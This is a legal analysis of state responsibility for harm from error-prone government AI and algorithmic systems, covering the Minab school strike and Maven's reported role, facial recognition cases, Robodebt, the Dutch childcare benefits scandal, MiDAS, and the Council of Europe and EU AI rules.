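On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles destroyed much of a primary school in the southern city of Minab while classes were under way. The United States used the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by Palantir, to help plan the campaign. In June, President Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose" and that "mistakes are made" (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). Even lawyers who accept honest mistake as a defense do not extend it to an attacker who failed to verify the target, so the case depends on how the mistake happened.

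The missiles were almost certainly American. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) reports that the investigative group Bellingcat identified a US Tomahawk cruise missile in video from the area. Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. The Trump administration has not directly accepted responsibility.

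The number of deaths is less certain. Iranian state media reported 168, most of them children (Associated Press, in Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). Human Rights Watch (2026) reported at least 175. In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, counted 157, including 123 children (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). The mission's count is the most recent but may not be final. Its chair told the Human Rights Council that the mission still had no access to Iran (UN Geneva, *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran*, 2026).

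### How a school stayed on the target list

The building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, but satellite images establish that its use changed. Human Rights Watch reviewed images showing that a wall separating the building from the base went up between February and September 2016, according to *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* by Kumar (2026), who works for the organization. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) that by 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field.

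In several accounts, unnamed officials said that American records of the site were out of date. The New York Times reported that Central Command officers drew up the strike coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Bloomberg's sources said that military records still labeled the site as a Guard facility.

An American analyst recorded the change in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

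The New York Times also reported that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, three years after the wall went up and a year after the images showing the soccer field. Its age alone would then not explain the mistake. Either nobody looked at it closely or the people who did failed to recognize a school.

It is not known which reviews took place before the strike. Albergotti (2026) describes the usual procedure in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. A fixed site like the Minab base goes onto a list that Central Command maintains and military lawyers examine, and reviewers look at the site again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. An optional step, target vetting, checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former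 senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step for first-day strikes would be unthinkable, but nobody has said publicly whether Central Command carried it out.

Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that only a handful of positions came back for the Iran operations. A full team might still have missed the mistake if its members had relied on the same database.

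No account suggests that software ordered or launched the attack. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or blast damage from an attack on the base. Kumar reports at least seven impact sites in the neighboring compound, including one on the roof of a medical clinic. The names of the people who approved these aim points are not public.

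### The dispute over Maven's part

The Maven Smart System combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports in one program. It can suggest targets, rank them and help staff choose munitions, and it uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to search and summarize documents. The early Project Maven models that the US military used in Somalia did much less: they detected objects in video. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said they relied on the Maven Smart System in Iran to identify top-priority targets and choose weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours.

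Maven's use in the campaign is therefore well established, but its part in choosing the school is disputed. Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign, blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. They said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, but the Minab base was a fixed site it had already identified. They also thought AI might have prevented the disaster, because a closer analysis of the images or even an internet search could have revealed the school. In March, Bo also thought AI was unlikely to have been the main cause, based on early New York Times reporting.

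Bloomberg published a different account in September, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said Maven had recommended the mislabeled site for the first day and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. According to 凤凰网's summary of American reporting, some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about possible targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

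These accounts conflict less than Semafor's headline suggests. In both, the error began with a label that people had failed to update, but they differ on whether Maven also contributed to the strike. Bloomberg's sources seem better placed to know, because they took part in the review, while Albergotti's sources mostly described how the military usually selects such targets. But Bloomberg's sources are also anonymous, and officials whose own checks failed have an incentive to blame the software.

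If Bloomberg's account is right, ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures are old and have little bearing on Minab, where Maven reportedly passed on a label that was already wrong and did not have to recognize anything in a photograph. Maven's error tendency would be to recommend sites based on outdated records, which could affect every site whose use had changed since someone last updated the database.

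### What the UN mission found

The mission reported in mid-September that it had "reasonable grounds to believe" the United States had committed a war crime. This standard is lower than the one for a criminal conviction, and the report is not legally binding. Lotz quotes the mission's finding that the United States did not meet its duty to do "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military target.

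News accounts differ on which war crime the mission named. EconoTimes reports it as "making a civilian object the object of an attack". A UN statement quoted by the Associated Press names launching indiscriminate attacks, and so do Lotz and *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), a UN News article reprinted by Global Issues. The UN statement is better evidence than EconoTimes. However, it describes the Minab strike together with one on a sports complex in Lamerd, for which Central Command denies responsibility, so it may have simplified separate findings.

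The first charge fits a missile aimed at a school, while the second fits an attack launched without establishing that the target was military. The mission's finding that the missiles hit their intended point seems to fit the first charge better. Its finding on verification supports the conclusion that the attacker breached the duty to take precautions, whichever charge applies.

None of the findings in these reports concerns AI, and the finding on verification does not depend on whether AI was used. US officials did not answer the mission's requests for information. The White House then rejected the mission's conclusions, and the State Department said it gave them no credibility. In the replies quoted by the Associated Press, neither explained how anyone had verified the target.

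### Did the United States know that it was a school?

If the report about the analyst is correct, part of the US government had known since 2019 that the building was no longer a military facility. The officers who approved the strike may not have known. As argued earlier, a state should count as knowing what an official had a duty to pass on, or what the people using the information had good reason to ask for. An analyst who records changes at possible targets does so for the people who might attack those targets. The government should not be able to defend itself by saying that it never connected the two systems.

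The case for constructive knowledge is strong even without the note. Reuters found years of public online activity about the school, whose website had photographs of girls in uniform. The school also appeared in Iranian business listings.

The United States also had notice of this kind of failure. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the target database. In Syria in the mid-2010s, target data were sometimes 10 or 20 years old. In 1999, an outdated map contributed to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A warning that target records are often old is specific enough to act on, because an officer can respond by checking when someone last confirmed what a building was.

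### Was a better check feasible?

The United States accepts that the duty to take feasible precautions is customary law. *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Natali Gbele, Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) cites Milanovic's argument that the military could presumably have identified the school, since journalists did so from public sources. Amnesty International (2026) concluded that the attack pointed to a failure to take feasible precautions.

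The journalists had an easier task than Central Command because they already knew which building to investigate, while Central Command had to check more than a thousand targets for the first day alone. Even so, if it takes half an hour to compare a current image of a site with an old one and search for its name online, checking 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, or ten hours each for 50 analysts. The base was a fixed target that planners had probably chosen long before, so they could have spread this work over the weeks or months before the war.

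Automation could have made the check even easier. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts favor automatically comparing target lists with public services such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person. This would probably produce false alarms, but wasting a few hours is much less serious than bombing a school.

Urgency is a weak excuse, because the building was not going to move. If nobody could confirm its use by February 28, the military could have left it off the first day's target list. Anyone arguing that this would have lost the element of surprise would need evidence that this building mattered to the opening attack.

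### Was the mistake reasonable?

The best defense of the United States is that the people who approved the strike apparently believed the building was military and had an official record to support that belief. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt it unless they compared current images with older ones. The law requires feasible care, and no army can keep every record up to date.

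The Pentagon's Law of War Manual gives this defense some legal support. Kumar explains that under the manual, attackers should judge targets in good faith on the information available at the time, and mistakes in conducting attacks do not by themselves breach the duty to take precautions. Kumar also describes Brian Cox, a retired military lawyer, as generally skeptical that mistaken strikes are unlawful.

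However, more than 100 US-based international law experts, including Harold Koh and Michael Schmitt, said in April that the strike probably violated the law of armed conflict. Kumar writes that Australia, France and several other countries interpret the duty to take precautions as requiring accurate intelligence about protected buildings and civilian life before an attack. The manual's own presumption that buildings are protected also weakens the defense.

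Much of this disagreement is about what counts as available information. The mistake may have been reasonable if only the information on the reviewer's screen counts, but it almost certainly was not if the same government's existing records and what a short search would have found also count. The broader reading is better for state responsibility, because the narrower one would let a state make its mistakes reasonable by keeping its reviewers badly informed.

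The case for a breach is therefore much stronger than the case against it. The United States had a system of review, unlike the crew that shot down MH17 without checking anything. But it also had far more time than that crew, and on the facts reported so far, its reviews missed a school that had been visible in satellite images for years. The defense would be much stronger if the Pentagon showed that analysts had compared recent images and had a good reason to think the building was still military.

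Whether anyone committed a war crime is more doubtful. Kumar explains that failing to take precautions is not automatically a war crime, and that international courts have often accepted recklessness as sufficient intent, while the US military generally requires a deliberate act. Bo thinks the failures were so obvious that the people responsible could hardly deny having intended an unlawful attack or accepted the risk of one. That inference is persuasive for a commander who knew the records were old and skipped the checks, but much weaker for a reviewer who saw a military label with no date on it. The 100 experts said more cautiously that the strike could be a war crime if evidence of recklessness emerged.

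### What depends on Maven

Most of the case against the United States would survive proof that Maven had nothing to do with the school.

| Conclusion | If Maven played no part | If Bloomberg's sources are right |
|---|---|---|
| The strike was an act of the United States | Holds | Holds |
| The United States knew or should have known about the school | Holds | Holds |
| It failed to verify the target properly | Very probably | Very probably, and overconfidence in Maven helps to explain why |
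| It relied on Maven without adequate safeguards | No basis in this case | Probably |
| Preventing a repetition requires changes to how staff use Maven | Does not follow | Follows, along with repairs to the database |

Bo's argument about configuration belongs in the fourth row. Bo says that such platforms let planners choose which data to use and can flag how old the data is. If Maven was drawing on outdated records, failing to set up these safeguards would itself breach the duty to take precautions. Bo's account is hard to reconcile with Palantir's reported statement that it is not responsible for identifying flaws in the intelligence. Perhaps Maven had such a function and Central Command did not use it properly, or staff relied on a warning that the software was never meant to give. Either would count against the United States, whether or not Palantir is also liable, because US officers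 had a duty to find out what the software checked before relying on it.

Gbele argues more broadly that commanders who use AI must verify that the system is reliable as well as verify the target. This is sensible, though an independent check of the target can make up for a lot of unreliability in the software. An officer who looked at a current photograph and saw a school would not need to know why Maven had recommended it as a target.

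The Pentagon has the records that could show what role Maven played. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By October 23, the Pentagon had not published them or announced a release date, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections. If a case reached an international court, the judges could follow the approach in Corfu Channel and draw inferences from circumstantial evidence, because the victims' families cannot obtain Maven's logs or the target file. The satellite images and the school's website would support an inference that nobody had checked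 properly, but they could not show whether Maven had recommended the building.

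## When does a known error make civilian government use unlawful?

People wrongly flagged by a civilian agency can usually get more evidence than the families in Minab, because they can sue in their own country's courts, and a public inquiry may later publish what officials knew. Courts and inquiries have condemned error-prone government systems on five main grounds: lack of a legal basis, discrimination, unfair procedure, failure to find out about errors, and interference with privacy beyond what the agency's aims justified. On most of these grounds, a claimant can win without proving that any official knew about the error.

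### The duty to find out

South Wales Police used AFR Locate to scan faces in public places and compare them with a watchlist. Edward Bridges argued that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, a British rule that requires public bodies to have due regard to equality when they make policy. The Court of Appeal agreed in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), although nobody had shown that the software was biased.

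A lower court had rejected the claim for lack of firm evidence of bias. The Court of Appeal thought this "put the cart before the horse", since the duty exists to stop public bodies from inadvertently overlooking information. If a force doesn't know whether its software makes more errors for some groups, it must take reasonable steps to find out. South Wales Police had made an initial equality assessment in April 2017 but had never checked the software for bias.

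The force did have some figures from a police officer who had reviewed 290 alerts from about a year of use, 208 of which were false. The false alerts concerned 124 men and 84 women, and the officer concluded that he had seen no bias. The judges pointed out that he did not know who had walked past the cameras without causing an alert, because the system deleted those people's data. Without that information, the same alerts are consistent with bias in either direction. Suppose the system had scanned 100,000 people. If half were women, the false positive rate would have been about 0.25 percent for men and 0.17 percent for women. If only 30 percent were women, it would have been about 0.18 percent for men and 0.28 percent for women.

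The manufacturer's evidence did not help the force either. An employee testified that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but said the exact makeup was commercially sensitive. The judges accepted that this secrecy might be understandable, but a public body cannot delegate its equality duty to a vendor. The force had obtained the statement only because Bridges sued.

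Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, present the case as a dispute about whether the government or the affected person should have to test for discrimination. It seems right to put that burden on the police, because Bridges could not run the software. A force that buys the software can test it without the training data, by running it on photographs of people whose identity and ethnicity the force already knows and counting the mistakes.

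The equality duty governs how a public body reaches a decision, but leaves the body to decide how much weight to give equality. A police force that tests its software rigorously, finds unequal error rates and continues to use it after serious thought may have complied. Once officials know about an error, a claimant therefore usually needs another legal ground to challenge the software's use.

### Four systems, two of them very simple

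Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax office wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. MiDAS was the system Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect fraud. British police use face search software on a national database of custody photographs.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS | British police face search |
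|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Spread yearly income evenly over every fortnight | Used nationality to help select parents for checks; officials reclaimed whole benefits over small mistakes | Spread quarterly income over every week; treated unanswered questions as fraud | Produced more false matches for women and for Black and Asian people |
| Who knew, and when | Government lawyers in 2014; a tribunal rejected averaged debts in 2017 | An internal lawyer and the national ombudsman criticized the treatment of parents in 2017 | Claimants' lawyers had raised the problem by 2015 | Police chiefs in September 2024; ministers that October |
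| Response | Continued until late 2019 | Superiors set the lawyer's advice aside | Ended fully automatic fraud findings in 2015 | Raised the match threshold, then reversed the change a month later |
| Legal finding | No legal basis | Discrimination and unlawful use of data | Claimants can sue over unfair procedure | No ruling yet on the database searches |
| Remedy | Refunds and settlements of A$112 million and A$475 million | At least €30,000 for each recognized victim; fines on the tax office | Refunds and a $20 million settlement | Replacement software, an inspection and individual claims |

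Robodebt and MiDAS went wrong without machine learning. Suppose an Australian fruit picker earned A$26,000 in the 13 fortnights of the harvest and nothing in the other 13, when she claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000. Anyone who understands averages can predict this error. It affects people with uneven incomes, who are also likely to need benefits for part of the year. When Australia's Federal Court approved the first settlement in 2021, it noted that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of about A$1.76 billion against some 433,000 people.

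The Dutch tax office used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, but much of the harm came from a rule that officials applied. They read the law as requiring parents to repay the entire benefit if even a small part of their costs was unproven. The courts supported this reading until 2019. The rule would have ruined families over a missing receipt even if the model had flagged only genuine mistakes.

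### Which grounds depend on knowledge?

Whether an agency knew of an error is irrelevant if it had no legal power to do what it did. Australian law required officials to assess income fortnight by fortnight and to have evidence before demanding money. In November 2019, the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that averaged income could not establish the debt claimed from Deanna Amato. The debt would have been invalid even if every official had trusted the average.

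Police need a sufficiently clear legal framework to interfere with privacy, and Bridges also won because the force lacked one. Fortune's *U.K. facial recognition pilots broke privacy, data protection and equality laws* (2020) reports that the judges found "no clear guidance" on where the force could use the cameras or whom it could put on a watchlist. This would have made the use unlawful even if the software had been perfectly accurate.

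A government's use of error-prone software can still be lawful. In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police*, two claimants challenged the London Metropolitan Police's policy on live face recognition. The system had mistaken Thompson, a Black community worker, for his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The High Court upheld the policy in April 2026 because it limits where officers can use the cameras and whom they can look for.

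The claimants did not rely on the equality duty or argue that the policy was disproportionate, so the court did not decide how much error the law allows. Page (2026) also concludes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. Starkey (2026) reports in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the case was set to go to appeal.

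A procedure can also be unlawfully unfair when the agency doesn't know about the error. MiDAS sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people had stopped checking, and treated silence as an admission of fraud. The agency could then seize tax refunds and impose a penalty of four times the disputed amount. The US Constitution entitles people to notice and a chance to respond before the state takes their property. In 2019, a federal appeals court refused to give the officials immunity at an early stage of one case, and in 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state.

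A known error rate can strengthen a procedural due process claim. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the procedure the state owes someone depends partly on the risk of a wrong decision and on how much another safeguard would reduce that risk. An agency that knows most of its fraud findings are wrong has a much weaker case for skipping a hearing.

In British and European discrimination law, a practice can discriminate indirectly if it puts a group at a particular disadvantage without good justification, whatever officials intended or knew. But an agency that knew about the error will find the practice harder to justify, because it will struggle to explain why it rejected a fairer alternative. A claim under the US Constitution's equality guarantee generally requires proof of a discriminatory purpose, so even officials who knew that their software erred more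 often for Black women might not be in breach unless they had adopted it for that reason.

The Dutch case was less subtle, because the tax office had used nationality as a direct input to its model. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this was discriminatory and fined the office €2.75 million the following year.

To decide whether an interference with privacy is disproportionate, a court weighs the harm against the benefit, and error rates affect both. Bridges lost on this ground because the judges considered the use of the cameras proportionate, as the law firm Gowling WLG's *Facial recognition* points out. But in February 2020, a court in The Hague struck down the legislation for SyRI, a different Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, largely because the system was too opaque for anyone to check whether it achieved a fair balance.

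Proof of what officials knew matters most when a claimant alleges deliberate misconduct. The judge who approved Robodebt's first settlement thought the evidence did not show that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. A royal commission then published the legal warnings from 2014 and concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Claimants went back to court and alleged misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were reckless about it. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

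### What British police did with their test results

Police across the United Kingdom can compare a face from a security camera or phone with about 19 million custody photographs. They run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software with 3,513 searches for people who were in a test database and 3,914 for people who were not. The results depended heavily on the match threshold.

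| Person in the submitted photograph | False match at threshold 0.8 | False match at threshold 0.9 | Correct match at threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04 percent | 0 | 91 percent |
| Asian | 4.0 percent | 0 | 98 percent |
| Black | 5.5 percent | 0 | 87 percent |

At the lower threshold, the false match rate was 9.9 percent for Black women and 0.4 percent for Black men. At the higher threshold, the software made no false matches but missed about 8 percent of the people it should have found. Error rates may be higher in police work, because most of the test photographs were good and the test database held only about 180,000 images. The real database holds roughly a hundred times as many, so it contains more lookalikes.

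The risk of a false match falls on people whose custody photographs are in the database and who happen to look like the person in the submitted photograph, and usually not on that person.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The chiefs ordered a higher threshold, but withdrew the order a month later after forces complained of fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56 to 14 percent. Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* records. The data protection regulator, the ICO, found out only in late November 2025, and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

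The Home Office and the police chiefs would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces were using. But the Home Office has said that at the police's operational setting, the software finds over 99 percent of the people in the database. At a threshold of 0.9 it found 91.9 percent, so the police's setting must have been lower.

At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have cut the number with a potential match from 14,000 to 3,500. It isn't clear how many of the lost leads were correct. If real searches gave results like those in the laboratory, most would have been false. But blurred security camera images get lower scores even when the match is correct, so the police probably lost many real suspects as well.

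After September 2024, the police could hardly argue that they did not know about the bias, so a court would have to decide whether they could justify the lower threshold. The strongest evidence against them is that they briefly used a fairer alternative, which their own documents acknowledged had significantly reduced the bias. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

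The police can reasonably reply that a match is only a lead, not grounds for arrest, and that a false match does little harm if an operator discards it within a minute. Missing a rapist whose photograph is in the database does great harm. But this argument supports a lower threshold mainly for serious crimes, and the police had apparently applied one threshold to everything. It also assumes that operators do discard the false matches.

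### "A human made the decision"

The Home Office relies on human checks. It says that a trained operator and an investigating officer look at every match, and that investigators always seek other evidence before acting. The Court of Appeal had already rejected a similar defense in *Bridges*, where two people had to agree before anyone approached a member of the public. The equality duty required the force to find out about bias in the software, and a later human check could not do that. The judges added that people also make mistakes, especially when identifying strangers.

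Michigan's experience supports the judges' doubts. The state later reviewed 62,784 of the fraud findings from the MiDAS period. It reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 that the software had made alone, and 44 percent of the 22,589 in which a person had taken some part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so human involvement does not necessarily explain the lower rate. Even so, a person had taken some part in nearly 10,000 of the findings that were reversed.

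No comparable figure exists for the British police. The National Physical Laboratory left human review out of its test, and the Home Office published no data on how many false matches operators catch. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches by November 2025, but on January 8, 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary committed 100 miles away from him.

Thames Valley Police conceded that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. The force nevertheless denied racial profiling on the ground that officers had compared the pictures themselves. This reply is unconvincing, because two faces that the software matches are likely to look alike to an officer too. Choudhury is claiming damages for false imprisonment and for breaches of privacy, data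 protection and equality law (Doughty Street Chambers, *Automated facial recognition software*, 2026).

Human review can fail even when the resemblance is poor. *Mirren settles unlawful arrest claim against the Chief Constable*, published by the barristers' chambers One Pump Court, describes a man whom South Wales Police arrested after an operator picked him out as a possible match. He had been detained for about 13 hours when his solicitor asked to see the suspect's picture and immediately saw that it was someone else. The force settled his claim.

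An American judge addressed the defense more directly in November 2026. A detective in Florence, Kentucky, had allegedly relied on face recognition alone to identify Alain Vizcay Osorio as a check fraud suspect, although his department's policy allowed matches to be used only as leads. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

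The detective in that case had also obtained a warrant, so two people had made decisions. The judge saw good reason to think nobody would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Approval by a person is therefore weak protection if that person doesn't know a machine supplied the evidence. The ruling is early, and the detective denies wrongdoing.

Osorio did not need to prove that the detective knew the software's error rate, because police must have adequate grounds for any arrest. The defense that a human made the decision can backfire, because it draws the court's attention to what that person knew. Officers who have read that a match is only a lead will find it harder to explain why they treated it as proof.

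The defense would be much stronger if an agency had tested its reviewers and found that they caught most of the software's errors. An army could run a similar test on its reviewers using known civilians.

### Face matching by US immigration officers

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has reportedly given a face match more authority than British police give one. Its officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and compare their faces with government records. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said in October 2025 that ICE officials had told the committee that a match was a "definitive" determination of someone's status and that an officer could disregard a birth certificate that contradicted it.

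If that is the practice, it reverses the usual safeguard, because officers would use the match to reject the corroborating evidence. 404 Media reported in January 2026 that the app had given two different wrong names for the same detained woman. One case cannot establish an error rate, but it shows that officers can't safely treat a match as proof of identity. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, maintains that its use of the app is lawful. Illinois and Chicago challenged the face scanning that month in a wider lawsuit over immigration enforcement.

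The dispute may soon affect more people. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026) reported in June that the agency wanted to provide its technology to thousands of police officers. A citizen detained solely because of a match could naturally rely on the Kentucky judge's reasoning, though other courts do not have to follow it.

### What the Council of Europe's AI convention would add

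These cases rest on general rules about policing, welfare, equality and privacy. In September 2024, the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened for signature a treaty specifically about AI. It applies to public authorities and private companies acting on their behalf.

Article 16 is the most relevant to known errors. States must adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights. These measures include monitoring, recording actual and potential harm and, where appropriate, testing a system before its first use and after significant changes. States must also seek to ensure that they adequately address harmful effects, and consider whether some uses require a moratorium or ban. A government that found unequal error rates and recorded them without acting would have trouble meeting these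 duties.

The treaty also makes it harder for states to argue that a person took the final decision. Under Article 14, people must have enough information to contest decisions that an AI system "substantially informed", as well as those it made. Choudhury's arrest would seem to qualify. He did not learn that face recognition had picked him out until after he complained.

Much of the treaty's wording is loose. States must "adopt or maintain measures", often "as appropriate", so a single false match would not normally breach it. The treaty does not cover national defense, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. A government might invoke that second exception for some immigration checks.

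The treaty might also exclude the simplest systems, because it defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate an output. The police face search clearly fits that definition, but Robodebt's formula divided a year's income by 26 and arguably inferred nothing. A state could then owe fewer duties under the treaty for a crude calculation than for a sophisticated model, even if the calculation did more harm.

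The convention is not yet in force, so it binds no one as a treaty. According to Council of Europe information on the treaty, it takes effect three to four months after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council member states. By October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United Kingdom and the United States, but one ratification, which the European Union made in May. Because the EU is not a Council member state, at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states.

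## How does present law divide responsibility among developers, procurers and operators?

Until the Council of Europe's convention takes effect, the duties of those who build, buy and use government AI come mostly from national and EU law. International law treats the ministry that buys a system and the army that uses it as one state, and a private developer is usually not part of that state. National and EU law can give each of the three its own duties, which makes sense because they know and control different things.

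| | Usually knows | Usually controls |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained the system and how the system did in tests | Design, training data and updates |
| Procurer | What the state asked for, what the developer promised and how the acceptance tests went | Requirements, contract terms and the decision to buy |
| Operator | Where and on whom the state uses the system, and which outputs turned out wrong | Thresholds, checks and the decision to act |

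Often the developer, procurer and operator could not predict the harm alone. The developer of the invented army's target recommender may know that it flags people who visit many addresses, but not that the army will use it in a city with 3,000 taxis. The officers who operate it know about the taxis but not the training data. Someone has to combine the developer's test results with the officers' local knowledge. The procurer could do this before deployment by requiring a test on local data, though it may have less technical skill than the developer and know less about the city than the officers.

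### Providers and deployers under the EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act divides duties for "high-risk" systems between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it. High-risk systems include remote face recognition and software that public authorities use to grant or withdraw benefits, so the invented face search and fraud detector would probably both qualify in an EU country.

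Under the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, the provider must give deployers instructions that state the accuracy they can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. The instructions must also cover foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The provider must report how the system performs on specific groups "when appropriate". That phrase leaves some room for argument, but such figures seem appropriate for any face search software.

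The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk of the kind the Act covers, they must tell the provider and the regulator and suspend use. This duty to suspend is much clearer than anything in due diligence. If it had applied to the British police chiefs who learned that their face search was biased, they would have had to consider suspending the software and could not simply have weighed the bias against lost leads. Article 26 also forbids police from relying solely on a face search of recorded images to make a decision that harms someone legally.

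The Act has no separate category for procurers. Its definition of a provider, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, includes a public authority that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. A ministry that commissions its own fraud detector can therefore take on all of a provider's duties. But a ministry that buys a finished product for other agencies to use may have few duties under the Act, even if it chose the product without reading the test results.

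### What the 2026 delay means

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them on the ground that technical standards and national supervision were not ready and compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the prohibitions and the rules on general-purpose models continue to apply. The transparency duties that began in August 2026, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, also remain in force.

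| High-risk systems | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as face recognition and public benefits | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products | August 2, 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By August 2, 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

A police force that started using face search software in 2025 could therefore wait until August 2030 for the accuracy figures that Article 13 requires, although equality and data protection law would still apply. The rule on older systems also gives agencies a reason not to fix flawed models. From December 2027, an agency that redesigns a model to fix a flaw may have to comply immediately, whereas it would have until 2030 if it left the model alone.

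The same regulation usefully extends to deployers a permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An agency will find it harder to say that privacy law prevented it from checking whether its software treated groups differently. But the regulation weakens the duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now need only take measures to support that understanding.

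### The military exclusion

The AI Act does not apply to the target recommender. It excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a public body or a private company (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*).

The AI Act's exclusion depends on how software is used, so the same software can be exempt in one use and covered in another. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, a police force that borrows the army's software to look for suspects must make sure the software complies with the Act. A company that sells one product to both armies and police forces must comply as a provider, but the army's use remains exempt. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security, which the Act excludes, is hard to distinguish from public security, which it covers.

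Recital 24 justifies the exclusion partly on the ground that public international law is a more appropriate framework for lethal force. This is reasonable for the army, which already has duties to review weapons and verify targets, but much less convincing for the developer, because those duties fall on the state. The Act does not require the developer to tell the army that its software confuses taxi drivers with couriers, so the army has to obtain that information by contract or through its own tests.

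### Two European directives on liability

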